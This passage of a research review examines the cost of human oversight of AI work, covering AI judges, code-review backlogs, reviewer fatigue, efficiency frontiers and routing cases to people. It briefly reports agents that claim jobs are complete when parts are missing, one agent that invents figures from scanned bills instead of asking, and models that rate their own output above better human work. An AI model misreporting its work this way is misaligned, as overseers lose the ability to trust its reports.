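Choosing which problem to work on is harder to score. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and compared their preferences with those of experienced researchers. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Guessing would give 50%, and with only 92 pairs a score of 60% is barely distinguishable from that. The test also treats the researchers' opinion as the right answer, so an AI with better judgement would lose marks for disagreeing with them. *TASTE* therefore can't show that a model that disagrees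 with experts chooses worse research.

### Advertisements, products and stories

Some of the best-known experiments on creative and commercial work did not test AI working alone. One is *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment with 791 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble. They worked on real product problems for a day, with or without AI, either alone or in pairs of one technical and one commercial specialist. One person with AI produced proposals about as good as those of two people without it. People without AI tended to propose solutions from their own speciality, while those with AI wrote more balanced proposals whatever their background.

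This is good evidence that AI can stand in for a colleague, but it doesn't show that the remaining person was needed. *The Cybernetic Teammate* concludes that human judgement is still valuable for choosing between ideas, because the AI mainly improved the ideas people came up with and not their choices among them. That may be right, but the study had no AI-only arm, so we can't tell whether the AI would have chosen worse.

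In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent on advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The partners shared a workspace where the agent could do everything a person could, including writing text, choosing pictures and creating new ones with the image generator DALL-E 3. The teams made 11,024 advertisements.

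Teams of one person and an AI agent made 50% more advertisements per worker than pairs of people. The pairs still made about a third more in total because they had two workers. The teams with AI wrote better text but had worse images. People could use the same image generator, so the agent was probably weak at choosing pictures.

Ju and Aral then ran the advertisements on the social network X, where they appeared almost five million times. Advertisements with better text got more clicks, and those with better images cost less per click. These advantages roughly balanced, so the two kinds of team did about equally well. An employer would therefore get 50% more advertisements per worker with no clear loss in results.

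An AI-only arm would have been easy to add here, because the agent could already perform every step. People gave it 17% more of the work than they gave a human partner, and made 62% fewer changes to the text themselves. Those who delegated more got better text and no worse images, which suggests that the agent alone might have done well. But people chose how much to delegate, and those who delegated more may have differed in other ways, such as giving clearer instructions.

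The advertisements from teams with AI also resembled one another more, and delegation was associated with greater similarity. McAuliffe (2026) reports in *Q&A* that researchers at Penn State University found the same loss of variety when they compared 68 pairs of people with 72 pairs made up of a person and an AI. The pairs took turns thinking of unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a brick or a fork, and writing stories. This study also didn't test AI working alone.

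The pairs with AI thought of about 12 uses per object and the human pairs about 10. The AI's ideas were longer, at 13 words against three, and seemed more original until the researchers adjusted for length. When the researchers pooled the ideas, those from the pairs with AI were much more alike than those from the human pairs. Even the people's own suggestions were less varied when they had an AI partner.

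Roger Beaty, one of the researchers, explains that people draw on their own experiences, while developers train a language model to be fairly predictable. Clin Lai, another of the researchers, suggests that people may have been less engaged when they worked with the AI. Using several AI systems may not solve the problem, because different models gave similar answers in other research that Lai points to.

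Loss of variety matters when someone wants to choose from many ideas. Suppose a company scores product ideas, and the scores of unaided ideas are normally distributed with an average of 50 points and a standard deviation of 10. The best of ten independent ideas will score 65.4 on average. Now suppose AI raises the average to 53 and leaves the standard deviation at 10, but makes the ideas so alike that half of the variance in their scores is common to all ten. The best of the ten will then score only 63.9 on average. In this made-up example, using AI lowers the best score by 1.5 points for a company that picks from ten ideas, even though it would add three points for a company that generates only one.

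AI working alone would probably produce even less variety, since advertisements were more alike when people delegated more to the AI. A company could limit this loss of variety by asking a few people for ideas before anyone consults the AI.

### Cheap checking, clear instructions and length

Opus 5.5 beat the experts at choosing experiments and at improving programs, and software scored the results of both tasks. Automatic scoring lets the AI try something as it works, check the score and drop what doesn't help. It also lets whoever ordered the work reject a bad final result and have the AI try again.

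The second advantage is easy to put in figures. Let c be the cost of one attempt by the AI, k the cost of checking it, p the chance that it is good enough, and h the cost of having a person do the task. If the check is reliable and each new attempt has the same chance of success, the average cost of getting one good result is (c + k)/p. The AI is cheaper than the person when:

(c + k)/p < h

At Wang and colleagues' prices, an attempt by the AI costs $2.39 and a freelancer costs $24.79. If 40% of the AI's attempts succeed, the AI is cheaper as long as each check costs less than $7.53. If a program can do the check for almost nothing, a good result costs about $6. But to check the spreadsheet of bills, someone has to read the bills again, which is most of the original job. If the check costs as much as the freelancer, a good result costs $68.

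This calculation favors the AI, because new attempts often fail for the same reason as the first. An agent that can't read a scanned bill won't read it on the tenth try. And if a person has to check the results, the AI is no longer working alone.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested the first advantage by hiding the score on four of their tasks. They told the model that a score existed but not how it was calculated, and removed the data it could have used to measure its progress. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison also favours the experts, who could see their scores. Still, both models lost at least half of their relative efficiency, as one would expect if much of their success came from being able to measure progress.

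An obvious answer is to have a second AI do the checking. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index, which opens the files and inspects them as a client would. The Center adjusted the judge until its acceptance rate matched that of human judges on older models, and then tried it on two newer ones:

| Model that did the work | Accepted by human judges | Accepted by the AI judge | Largest possible share of the AI judge's acceptances that people would also accept |
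|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 35% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 44% |

The last column rests on the assumption that the AI judge accepted everything the human judges did. Even then, a client who relied on the AI judge would receive more bad work than good. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and unfinished. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and look around, which AI agents still do badly.

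This AI judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, and the agents' work improved when a second AI criticised it and sent it back for revision. But deciding whether to accept the final result is harder. Hong found in November that models rated their own output above better work by people, so newer systems still have this problem. OpenAI has a similar difficulty with GDPval, its test of professional work. According to the Center for AI Safety, the test's automatic grader agrees with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agree with each other.

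Someone has to decide what counts as a good result before anyone can check it. At Epoch, the models did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's charts and still produced one with too much information, while an Epoch designer made a clean and simple chart. The agents whose web pages worked only on laptops might have needed only one more line in their instructions. But a client who hasn't thought of phones won't know to add that line, and clients pay professionals partly to think of such requirements.

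How long a job takes a person is a poor guide to whether AI can do it. In programming, tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for AI, but across the varied projects of the Remote Labor Index, the agents' success didn't fall as the professional's working time rose. The agents can't yet transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

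Long runs also go better than they used to, at least when the AI can see its score. In TasteVal, Fable 5.1 was still improving its submission after 30 of the 40 hours of computing in 43% of its runs, compared with 21% for GPT-5, an older model. When the AI can't see a score, an early mistake has more time to spread in a long job, as when GPT-6 Astra set up an experiment wrongly and then based its conclusions on it.

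In its daily work, Epoch now partly automates basic chart-making, a short and well-defined job. Hong and colleagues dropped it from their test because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time. A colleague can see in seconds whether such a chart is readable, but checking its numbers takes longer.

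## Speed, attention and fatigue in the person who checks

When work takes longer to check than to produce, the person who checks it sets the pace of the whole job, and a faster AI only adds to the backlog. Suppose an AI drafts 60 replies to customers an hour, and a reviewer who needs six minutes for each clears 10. The backlog grows by 50 an hour, so after an eight-hour day 400 drafts are waiting, which would take another 40 hours to review.

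The firm still produces more than it would without the AI. If a person needs 20 minutes to write a reply, she finishes three an hour alone and approves 10 an hour with the AI, which is 3.3 times as many. That ratio is the time needed to write a reply divided by the time needed to check one, so making the AI faster can't raise it. If the AI worked alone, the firm would send 60 replies an hour.

The firm could hire five more reviewers. Otherwise it has to sample the drafts, shorten the check or drop it. If the reviewer reads one draft in six, the AI sends the other 50 an hour on its own. If 5% of drafts are wrong, the AI makes six errors every two hours, and she sees one of them on average. The firm can at least use the sample to estimate how often the AI is wrong. If she instead spends one minute on every draft, each reply still has a person's name on it, but she has no time to look anything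 up.

### What happened to code review

Programmers have had this problem longer than most people. A developer who wants to change a shared program submits the changes as a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on the tools.

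The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. Across the company, total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share reviewed by at least one colleague fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

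Percentages hide some of what happened here, because the total was growing so fast. If the earlier shares describe early 2025, then for every 100 pull requests at that time the figures are roughly these:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague commented | 39 | 65 |
| A colleague approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No colleague reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

So colleagues commented on more pull requests than before, but approvals without comments almost tripled, and the number of pull requests no colleague looked at rose ninefold. The company sampled, shortened and dropped review at the same time, apparently without deciding in advance which code could go without review. The developer who submitted the code may still have read it, so this isn't quite AI-only execution.

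The results from He and colleagues are evidence only against a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. Automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or human reviews may never have caught much of this kind. Damage could also take longer to appear, and the researchers point out that their measures miss security incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

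Human reviewers didn't get faster. Pull requests marked as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval and merging than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. Developers chose when to adopt AI, so its contribution to the doubling is uncertain. The cautious estimate is that it raised a developer's output about 1.5 times, at a company where conditions were unusually good.

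The shortage of review seems to be worst around the heaviest users. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in public code projects on AI, pull requests with traces of AI were less likely to get a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This gap vanishes when the results are weighted by contributor. But for people operating fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

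The software company StrongDM instructs its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans", according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). Most firms instead use AI to help human reviewers. Developers in that study thought AI review improved quality and speed, but those who used it found it no easier to keep up.

### From code to finished software

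Review is one of several human steps between writing code and releasing a program. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from a year earlier. With every generation of tool included, developers made 180% more commits (saved batches of changes), worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases (the packaged versions that users install).

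The 180% figure for commits includes agents that work unattended, but the 30% figure for releases doesn't. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for unattended agents because such agents can't publish a release directly. Without them, the rise in commits was 140%, which is the fairer figure to compare with the 30%, though the gap is still very large.

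Demirer and colleagues explain it with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with fresh human effort. How well more of one can make up for a lack of the other is the elasticity of substitution, which they estimate at 0.25. Zero would mean not at all. If the two inputs have equal weight, which is a simplification, the formula for one stage is:

output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

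X is the code coming in and H is the human effort, and both start at 1. If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%.

This fits the queue of drafts, but the number of releases is an imperfect measure of developers' output. A developer can put twice as many improvements into one release, or may have no reason to publish more often. The number of new apps also rose in most of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. Faster review wouldn't increase the use of apps that people don't want. The company's review records are stronger evidence that human checking in particular is the bottleneck.

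### Watching for rare errors

A reviewer who has enough time can still miss things because her attention fades. People who watch for rare events detect fewer of them the longer they watch, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In Norman Mackworth's classic experiment, published in 1948 and prompted by the work of wartime radar operators, people watched a pointer move round a dial in small regular steps for two hours and had to report the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than 25% in each half hour after that.

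People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they have not been watching for long. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported an experiment in which people searched cluttered pictures for tools, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

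This is why a more accurate AI is harder to check. Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 AI answers at six minutes each, which takes 100 hours, and misses errors at the rates in that experiment:

| AI's accuracy | Errors | Errors she finds | Errors left | Hours of reading per error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 84 | 16 | 1.2 |
| 99% | 10 | 7 | 3 | 14.3 |

The better AI still leaves fewer errors at the end, so this is no reason to prefer a worse one. But the firm now pays for 14 hours of reading to remove one error, and the reviewer may go two working days without finding anything. Reading a contract is quite different from searching a picture, so the exact rates won't apply. A firm can measure its own rates by adding known errors to the queue, which also makes errors less rare.

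A checker's speed and accuracy depend on the kind of errors the AI makes as well as the number. In *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task*, Xu, Lien and Höllerer (2023) asked 78 professional annotators to mark every face in a set of videos so that software could blur the faces. One group worked without AI, a second got suggestions from a "restrained" AI that marked only faces it was sure of, and a third used a "zealous" AI that also marked doubtful cases. The annotators with the zealous AI finished sooner and missed fewer faces, although they had more false suggestions to remove. Deleting a false suggestion takes two clicks, while adding a missed face can mean adjusting a box in many frames.

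Reviewers of written work have the same trouble with omissions, because nothing on the page marks what is missing. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 41% said agents often reported a job as complete when parts were missing or broken.

### How tiring supervision is

Supervising agents can be demanding even for developers who say the agents reduce their workload. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 83% of developers said that agents reduced their workload and 72% said that tasks took less mental effort. But half of all respondents both reported a reduced workload and rated at least five supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Reviewing code they hadn't written most often received one of those ratings (59%), followed by keeping track of changes across files, sessions and agents (58%).

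These answers are compatible. An agent can take over the routine typing, during which a developer could half relax, and leave the developer making judgements for the whole hour. *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) distinguishes the strain of checking that the output is right from the strain of sorting through several plausible versions to get a usable one. The second can remain even when none of the versions contains a mistake.

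AI agents are also hard to supervise because the supervisor has to keep track of work she isn't doing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that current agents make this harder by displaying their processing in whatever form suits the software, rather than showing what a person needs to follow it. When most approvals are routine, people start making quick, habitual judgements, and they don't easily switch to careful ones in the middle of a task. Over-reliance may therefore come as much from the interface and the pace of the work as from trust in the AI.

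Bedard, Kropp and colleagues surveyed 1,488 full-time American workers for *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026). They define brain fry as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity, and they link it to intensive oversight of AI and to the extra work AI brings. Of those who used AI, 14% said they had experienced it, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). The people most at risk used several tools or oversaw several agents. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* gives rates of 26% in marketing, 18% in software development and about 9% among managers.

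Fourteen per cent is not a large share for a question about whether something has ever happened. Many people would presumably report mental fatigue from email. The survey also can't separate the effect of supervising agents from the habits of the people who do most of it, whom Bedard described to Axios as high performers. The researchers connect brain fry with more errors, but that finding also relies on workers' own reports. An experiment that gave the same people one agent on some days and five on others, and counted the errors they missed, would provide much stronger evidence.

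### A simulated factory

Firms want to know how to divide work without wearing people out. In *HAAS*, Pelechano, Mestre and colleagues (2026) simulated one worker and one AI sharing tasks in software or manufacturing, with no human participants. Each task gets one of five modes: human-only, copilot (the person leads), peer (equal shares), supervised (the AI leads and the person validates) and autonomous. A learning program picks the mode within rules the firm sets.

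The simulated worker's fatigue runs from 0 to 1. It rises by 0.07 per hour of work, and by more when tasks are complex or work switches between person and AI. It falls by 0.12 per hour of rest, but rest never removes all of it within a session. Skill starts to decline if the AI does more than 80% of the work for three or more cycles in a row. Pelechano and colleagues chose these numbers to be plausible given earlier research, and did not estimate them from data.

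Their most striking result is that strong rules against autonomous AI lowered both cost and fatigue in the standard manufacturing case. The costs below are in euros per batch or per software feature, and lower is better except for quality:

| | Cost | Hours per cycle | Quality | Fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing, no rules | 147.13 | 24.76 | 0.463 | 0.926 |
| Manufacturing, strong rules | 139.07 | 23.58 | 0.460 | 0.842 |
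| Manufacturing, AI only | 64.89 | 17.38 | 0.496 | 0.358 |
| Software, no rules | 161.48 | 23.13 | 0.502 | 0.734 |
| Software, strong rules | 199.05 | 24.33 | 0.438 | 0.757 |
| Software, AI only | 38.64 | 16.63 | 0.505 | 0.124 |

In software, the same level of rules made everything worse. Across eight scenarios, four in each field, having no rules worked best in four and strong rules worked best in the other four.

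Much of the fall in fatigue comes from how the simulation treats supervision. Strong rules raised supervised work from 18% of tasks to 83%. The worker's share of a supervised task shrinks automatically once fatigue passes 0.65, down to a minimum of 10%. At a fatigue of 0.926, she does only that minimum on a task that needs a moderate amount of judgement. Checking is therefore light work that gets lighter as she tires, whereas Mackworth's observers got worse at their task even though they had almost nothing to do. The researchers also wrote a quality bonus for shared work into the formula.

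The rules may have lowered the cost partly because the program hadn't learned much yet. It had eight cycles, and for the first three it followed a fixed starting policy. Strong rules determined 70% of its decisions. With 16 cycles and no rules, it reduced the cost to 135.60, lower than with strong rules over eight cycles. With moderate rules, the cost over 16 cycles was lower still, at 130.06, so rules may have some value beyond the early period. Pelechano and colleagues did not report results for strong rules over 16 cycles.

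The inputs almost directly determine that AI alone wins on cost, time and fatigue. A person costs €32 an hour and the AI €8 in manufacturing, compared with €50 and €2 in software. The quality formula also makes the AI far better than the person, who scores 0.230 alone in manufacturing. A firm with different wages, or with work that its staff do better than the AI, would get a different ranking. The simulation provides little evidence about loss of skill, because removing skill loss from the model left quality and fatigue unchanged over eight cycles.

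### Asking the person instead of making her watch

An experiment on emergency response appears to show how much time an approval step adds. *Human-Machine Social Hybrid Intelligence* (Melih, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI agents took 24.1 minutes on average to contain simulated chemical spills, while human experts took 55.2. Containment took 41.8 minutes when a human commander had to accept or reject the agents' whole plan, and 29.5 minutes when people and agents shared a workspace and divided the tasks. AI alone was the fastest but had the most casualties, 240 compared with 32 for the shared workspace.

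These numbers deserve very little weight. The study had six participants in a simulation the researchers had built, and the averages come from 20 runs per condition, so the same few people must have repeated the exercise many times. The approval condition was also very clumsy, since a rejection made the agents start again from nothing. The paper even calls a figure of its results a "placeholder". The order of the times is plausible, but the queue of drafts is a better reason to believe it than these measurements are.

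The evidence for involving the person only when the AI needs input is sounder, though still limited. In *Human Tool*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) had 32 people plan a trip or outline a story with GPT-4o, 16 on each task. Each person did the task in two 15-minute sessions. In one, the person led and used the AI as a tool. In the other, the AI ran the work and prompted the person for preferences, ideas or permission when it needed them.

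Travel plans met 87% of the requirements when the AI led and 73% when the person did. Stories were also better when the AI led, as rated by both an AI and 20 people. Participants reported about 20% less mental effort on the stories when the AI led, but the difference in effort on the travel plans could have been due to chance.

Tang and colleagues didn't test the AI working alone, so the improvement might have come from the AI taking charge, with the person's answers adding little. They suggest that the answers did matter, because the AI asked for things it couldn't easily infer, such as how someone would trade cost against comfort. They also didn't measure completion times. Some participants felt "carried along" by the AI, which would make it harder for them to notice its mistakes.

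Still, this arrangement could shorten the queue. A reviewer who clears 10 drafts an hour can keep up with an AI that writes 60, if it refers no more than one in six to her and those are the ones that need checking. The second condition is hard to meet. For example, the agent that couldn't read a set of scanned bills made up the figures instead of asking anyone.

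## The efficiency frontier: when a person's contribution pays for itself

Having a reviewer answer the AI's questions costs less than having her read every draft, but a firm still needs to know whether either is worth the money. It can start by plotting cost per case against error rate for each option. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The options that no other option dominates make up the efficiency frontier.

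Take an insurer that settles small claims. A person needs 20 minutes for a claim and costs $60 an hour. The AI costs 10 cents a claim, and checking its decision takes a reviewer six minutes. These figures are invented:

| Way of working | Cost per claim | Errors per 100 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Person only | $20.00 | 5.0 |
| AI decides, person approves | $6.10 | 2.5 |
| AI only | $0.10 | 4.0 |

The AI alone dominates the person alone because it is cheaper and makes fewer errors. Review costs $6 more than the AI alone but removes 1.5 errors per 100 claims, so both are on the frontier, and the choice between them depends on what an error costs. If review left 4.2 errors instead of 2.5, the AI alone would dominate review too. Review always adds the cost of the reviewer's time to the price of the AI, so it can be on the frontier only if it reduces errors. By this test, the mock AI in the hotel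 review experiment dominated the people who took its advice, while in the bird experiment both were on the frontier.

The efficiency frontier also depends on which options are compared. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) recommends the tie-break rule described under medical diagnosis if the saving from fewer errors exceeds the cost of the extra opinions. It compares this rule with decisions by people, singly or in groups. But where the AI alone is just as accurate as the tie-break, the AI is the better choice because it costs less.

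### What an error has to cost

Review pays when the errors it prevents cost more than the time it takes:

(AI's error rate − error rate after review) × cost of an error > wage × review time + cost of delay

A six-minute review at $60 an hour costs the insurer $6 per claim and lowers the error rate from 4.0% to 2.5%. Leaving delay aside, review pays only if an error costs more than $6/0.015, or $400. If waiting for the reviewer also costs $1.50 per claim, that threshold rises to $500. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) adds the cost of redoing the work whenever the checker finds an error. If that takes 20 minutes, each error removed costs another $20.

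Now suppose the insurer buys a better AI, and review lowers the error rate from 1.0% to 0.7%. The reviewer removes 30% of the AI's errors, not much less than the 37.5% she removed before, but there are far fewer to remove. Review now pays for itself only if an error costs more than $2,000. If her review instead raises the error rate from 1.0% to 1.1%, it never pays for itself, at least when all errors cost the same.

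The rule omits the price of the AI because the insurer pays it with or without a reviewer. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of checking it, and that this pushes firms to use unchecked work and accumulate hidden risks. A cheaper AI is no reason to stop a review that already pays for itself, but it can make new work worth doing only without review. For example, a task worth $3 to the firm justifies 10 cents of computing but not a $6 review.

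Firms may also skip review because someone else pays for the errors. If a wrong decision costs the insurer $150 and the customer $1,000, review that costs the insurer $400 per error prevented saves money overall, but the insurer loses $250 each time.

Some firms must have a person review the AI's work. For them, using AI saves money only if the AI and a reviewer together cost less than a person working alone, which again depends on how the cost of checking the work compares with the cost of producing it. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which is about regulated firms, advises buyers to ask a vendor whether the AI flags its own errors and whether they can trace its citations, since both affect how long a review takes.

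### How long to keep checking

A reviewer also has to decide how long to look. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, borrows a model from search theory. If a draft contains an error, the reviewer finds it after κ (kappa) minutes on average. The longer she has looked without finding one, the less likely it is that the next minute will turn one up, and she should stop when that minute costs more than it can be expected to save. This gives:

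checking time = κ × ln(q/q*), where q* = κ/(c − R)

Here q is the AI's error rate, c is the number of minutes a missed error adds later, and R is the time it takes to fix an error she finds. If q is below q*, she shouldn't check at all.

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, so q* is about 0.85%. If the AI makes an error in 4% of drafts, she should check each one for nearly eight minutes. If it makes an error in 1%, she should spend 50 seconds on each. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts still go out with an error. The better AI saves her time, but customers get no fewer errors until it is good enough to leave unchecked. To reduce errors before then, the firm could make them quicker to find, for example by having the AI link each figure to its source.

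The model also estimates the time lost when a reviewer trusts the AI too much or too little. If the AI makes errors in more than 8.5% of drafts and the reviewer thinks the rate is a tenth of what it is, she saves about 12 minutes per draft, but the firm loses 33.5 minutes once the extra errors are counted. A reviewer who overestimates the rate tenfold wastes only seven minutes.

Lijo tested this on AI reviewers that checked briefs against company filings. When the instructions gave an error rate ten times too low, the reviewers made seven fewer checks per brief, out of a possible nine, and the share of briefs with a missed error rose from zero to 22.5%. But even with the correct rate, they tended to check everything or nothing, whereas the formula predicts a gradual change. Nobody has yet run the test on people.

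Lijo also calculates that review time alone limits GPT-5's speedup on OpenAI's GDPval test to 3.6 times. The speedup is 1.12 to 1.39 times once an expert has redone whatever fails, according to OpenAI's paper. OpenAI had announced that leading models could do these tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that is true only if nobody checks the results.

### Paying for both

Zanardelli (2025), in *The human-machine paradox*, simulated firms that use a person, a machine or both. The firm keeps 40% to 60% of the value of a person's work and 70% to 90% of a machine's, and the rest covers costs. When it uses both, it pays both costs. With margins of 50% and 80%, for example, it keeps only 30%. Poor work also brings a penalty. The table gives the average net value for hard tasks, on a scale where perfect work without any costs would score 1:

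| Who does the hard tasks | Weaker machine | Stronger machine | Stronger machine, costly errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person only | 0.08 | 0.08 | −0.23 |
| Machine only | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Both, at their average quality | −0.04 | 0.09 | −0.25 |
| Both, at their average quality plus a bonus | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Both, at the better one's quality plus a bonus | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.18 |

On easy and medium tasks, the machine alone did best in all three settings. On hard tasks, a person and the machine together did best when the machine was weaker, or when it was stronger but errors were costly.

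The last row generously assumes that the team matches whichever partner does better on each task, then gets a bonus that makes its work up to twice as good. A real team doesn't know in advance which partner will do better. With the milder bonus, the stronger machine alone still beat the team, even when errors were costly. Zanardelli chose these values rather than measuring them, so they aren't a basis for a firm's decisions, but they give an idea of how much a team has to achieve. If the team's margin is 30% and the machine's is 80%, the team must produce about 2.7 times as much value to earn the same, before any penalties.

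### Sending only some cases to a person

The insurer doesn't have to pay for both the AI and a person on every claim. Suppose 80 of every 100 claims are easy and 20 are hard, and the AI gets 1% of the easy ones and 15% of the hard ones wrong. Working alone, it makes 0.8 + 3.0 = 3.8 errors. If a person who gets 8% of the hard claims wrong handles those 20 instead, the total falls to 0.8 + 1.6 = 2.4 errors, and the person works on only a fifth of the claims.

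To compare this routing with the alternatives, suppose also that a person gets 4% of the easy claims wrong, and that a reviewer removes a third of the errors in whatever she reads. Times and wages are as before:

| Way of working | Cost of human time per 100 claims | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | $0 | 3.8 |
| AI does all, person reviews the 20 hard ones | $120 | 2.8 |
| AI does 80, person does the 20 hard ones | $400 | 2.4 |
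| AI does all, person reviews all | $600 | 2.5 |
| Person does all | $2,000 | 4.8 |

Reviewing everything is off the frontier because it costs more than routing and leaves more errors. The first three options are on it. Reviewing the hard claims costs $120 for each error it removes. Routing them to a person instead costs another $280 and removes only another 0.4 errors, or $700 per additional error. Compared directly with the AI alone, routing costs $286 per error removed. That figure makes routing look like a better buy than it is, because the insurer could get most of the improvement for $120.

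Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, argued early on that automation is a choice of which cases to give the algorithm, and not only a contest between it and people. The rule for a single case is much like the rule for review. Give it to a person if:

(AI's chance of error − person's chance of error) × cost of an error > cost of the person's time

As human time gets more expensive, fewer cases pass this test. If an error costs the insurer $500, having a person review the hard claims saves money at $60 an hour but not at $250 an hour, so at the higher wage the AI handles every claim alone. Fewer cases also pass as the AI improves. Once it gets fewer than 8% of the hard claims wrong, giving them to a person instead adds errors at any wage. At $60 an hour, even having a person review them costs more than it saves once the AI's error rate on them falls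 below 3.6%.

*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) found the same pattern in a statistical procedure where an AI scores cases and people verify some of them. Compared with the cheaper of people alone and AI alone, this combination saved the most when human answers were moderately priced. Presumably a firm might as well ask people about every case when their answers are very cheap, and rely on AI alone when they are very expensive. The saving also grew from 35% to 39% as the permitted error rate fell from 5% to 0.01%.

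### How a router learns which cases are hard

The insurer in the example knew which claims were hard, but a real insurer has to predict this. It needs information about the person's errors as well as the AI's, because a claim that both would get wrong isn't worth sending to the person.

According to *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025), Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri in 2016 introduced training a predictor together with a rule for when to defer, and Madras and colleagues later extended the method to account for the human expert's decisions. Training both together lets the AI give up accuracy on cases that people handle well and improve on those they find difficult. But this training requires paying experts to answer cases, and most of this research leaves out that cost.

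*Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) trains the AI and the router on records of past human decisions instead. These records are cheap but incomplete. For example, a lender knows whether a borrower repaid at 12% interest, but not whether they would have repaid at 9%. The system can also learn which person is good at which cases. It sends people any case that looks unlike the records, because the AI's predictions are least reliable there.

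The simplest router sends a person every case where the AI's confidence falls below some level. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind. The task was to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid judgements that agreed. The checker was right 87.7% of the time. People working alone were right 75.1% of the time, or 80.6% when several of them voted.

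The AI's confidence was 62% or lower on 280 sentences. The AI was right on 60.5% of these, and the people's vote was right on 71.3%. Giving people those 280 sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues picked the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain may be slightly overstated, but a range of other thresholds also worked.

Routing resulted in about 30 fewer errors. Each of the 280 sentences got 5.5 ratings on average, and people made about 25 ratings an hour, so the work would have taken about 61 hours, or roughly two hours for each error removed. That is worthwhile for a medical leaflet but not for a film quiz.

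Showing people the AI's search results and quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, raised accuracy to 91.3%. Showing them its verdict and confidence made them rely on the AI too much. But as people gained practice, even the search results and quotations stopped helping, so a firm needs to keep revisiting what it shows them.

Jain and colleagues had a fairly reliable measure of confidence, but asking a model how sure it is tends to work badly, according to earlier research cited in *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026). Bachar, Levi and colleagues trained a second, simple model to predict when a language model would make a mistake in content moderation, which means finding posts or videos that break a platform's rules. The second model used the probabilities the language model gave to each possible answer, its stated confidence, and whether it reported too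 little evidence or an unclear rule. Combining these signals gave a better trade-off between accuracy and cost than existing measures of uncertainty. The firm can also use the last signal to decide whether to send a case to a senior reviewer, such as when an image is blurred, or to rewrite an unclear rule.

Their figures show how much the value of a review depends on the estimated cost of a mistake. They estimated that cost from the revenue lost when customers leave, and set the cost of a review at 64% of it. Tossing a coin on a yes-or-no question would then be cheaper than asking a reviewer, because a coin is wrong half the time and so would cost, on average, 50% of a mistake. The estimate leaves out harm to the people who see a violent video, although preventing that harm is much of the reason for moderation.

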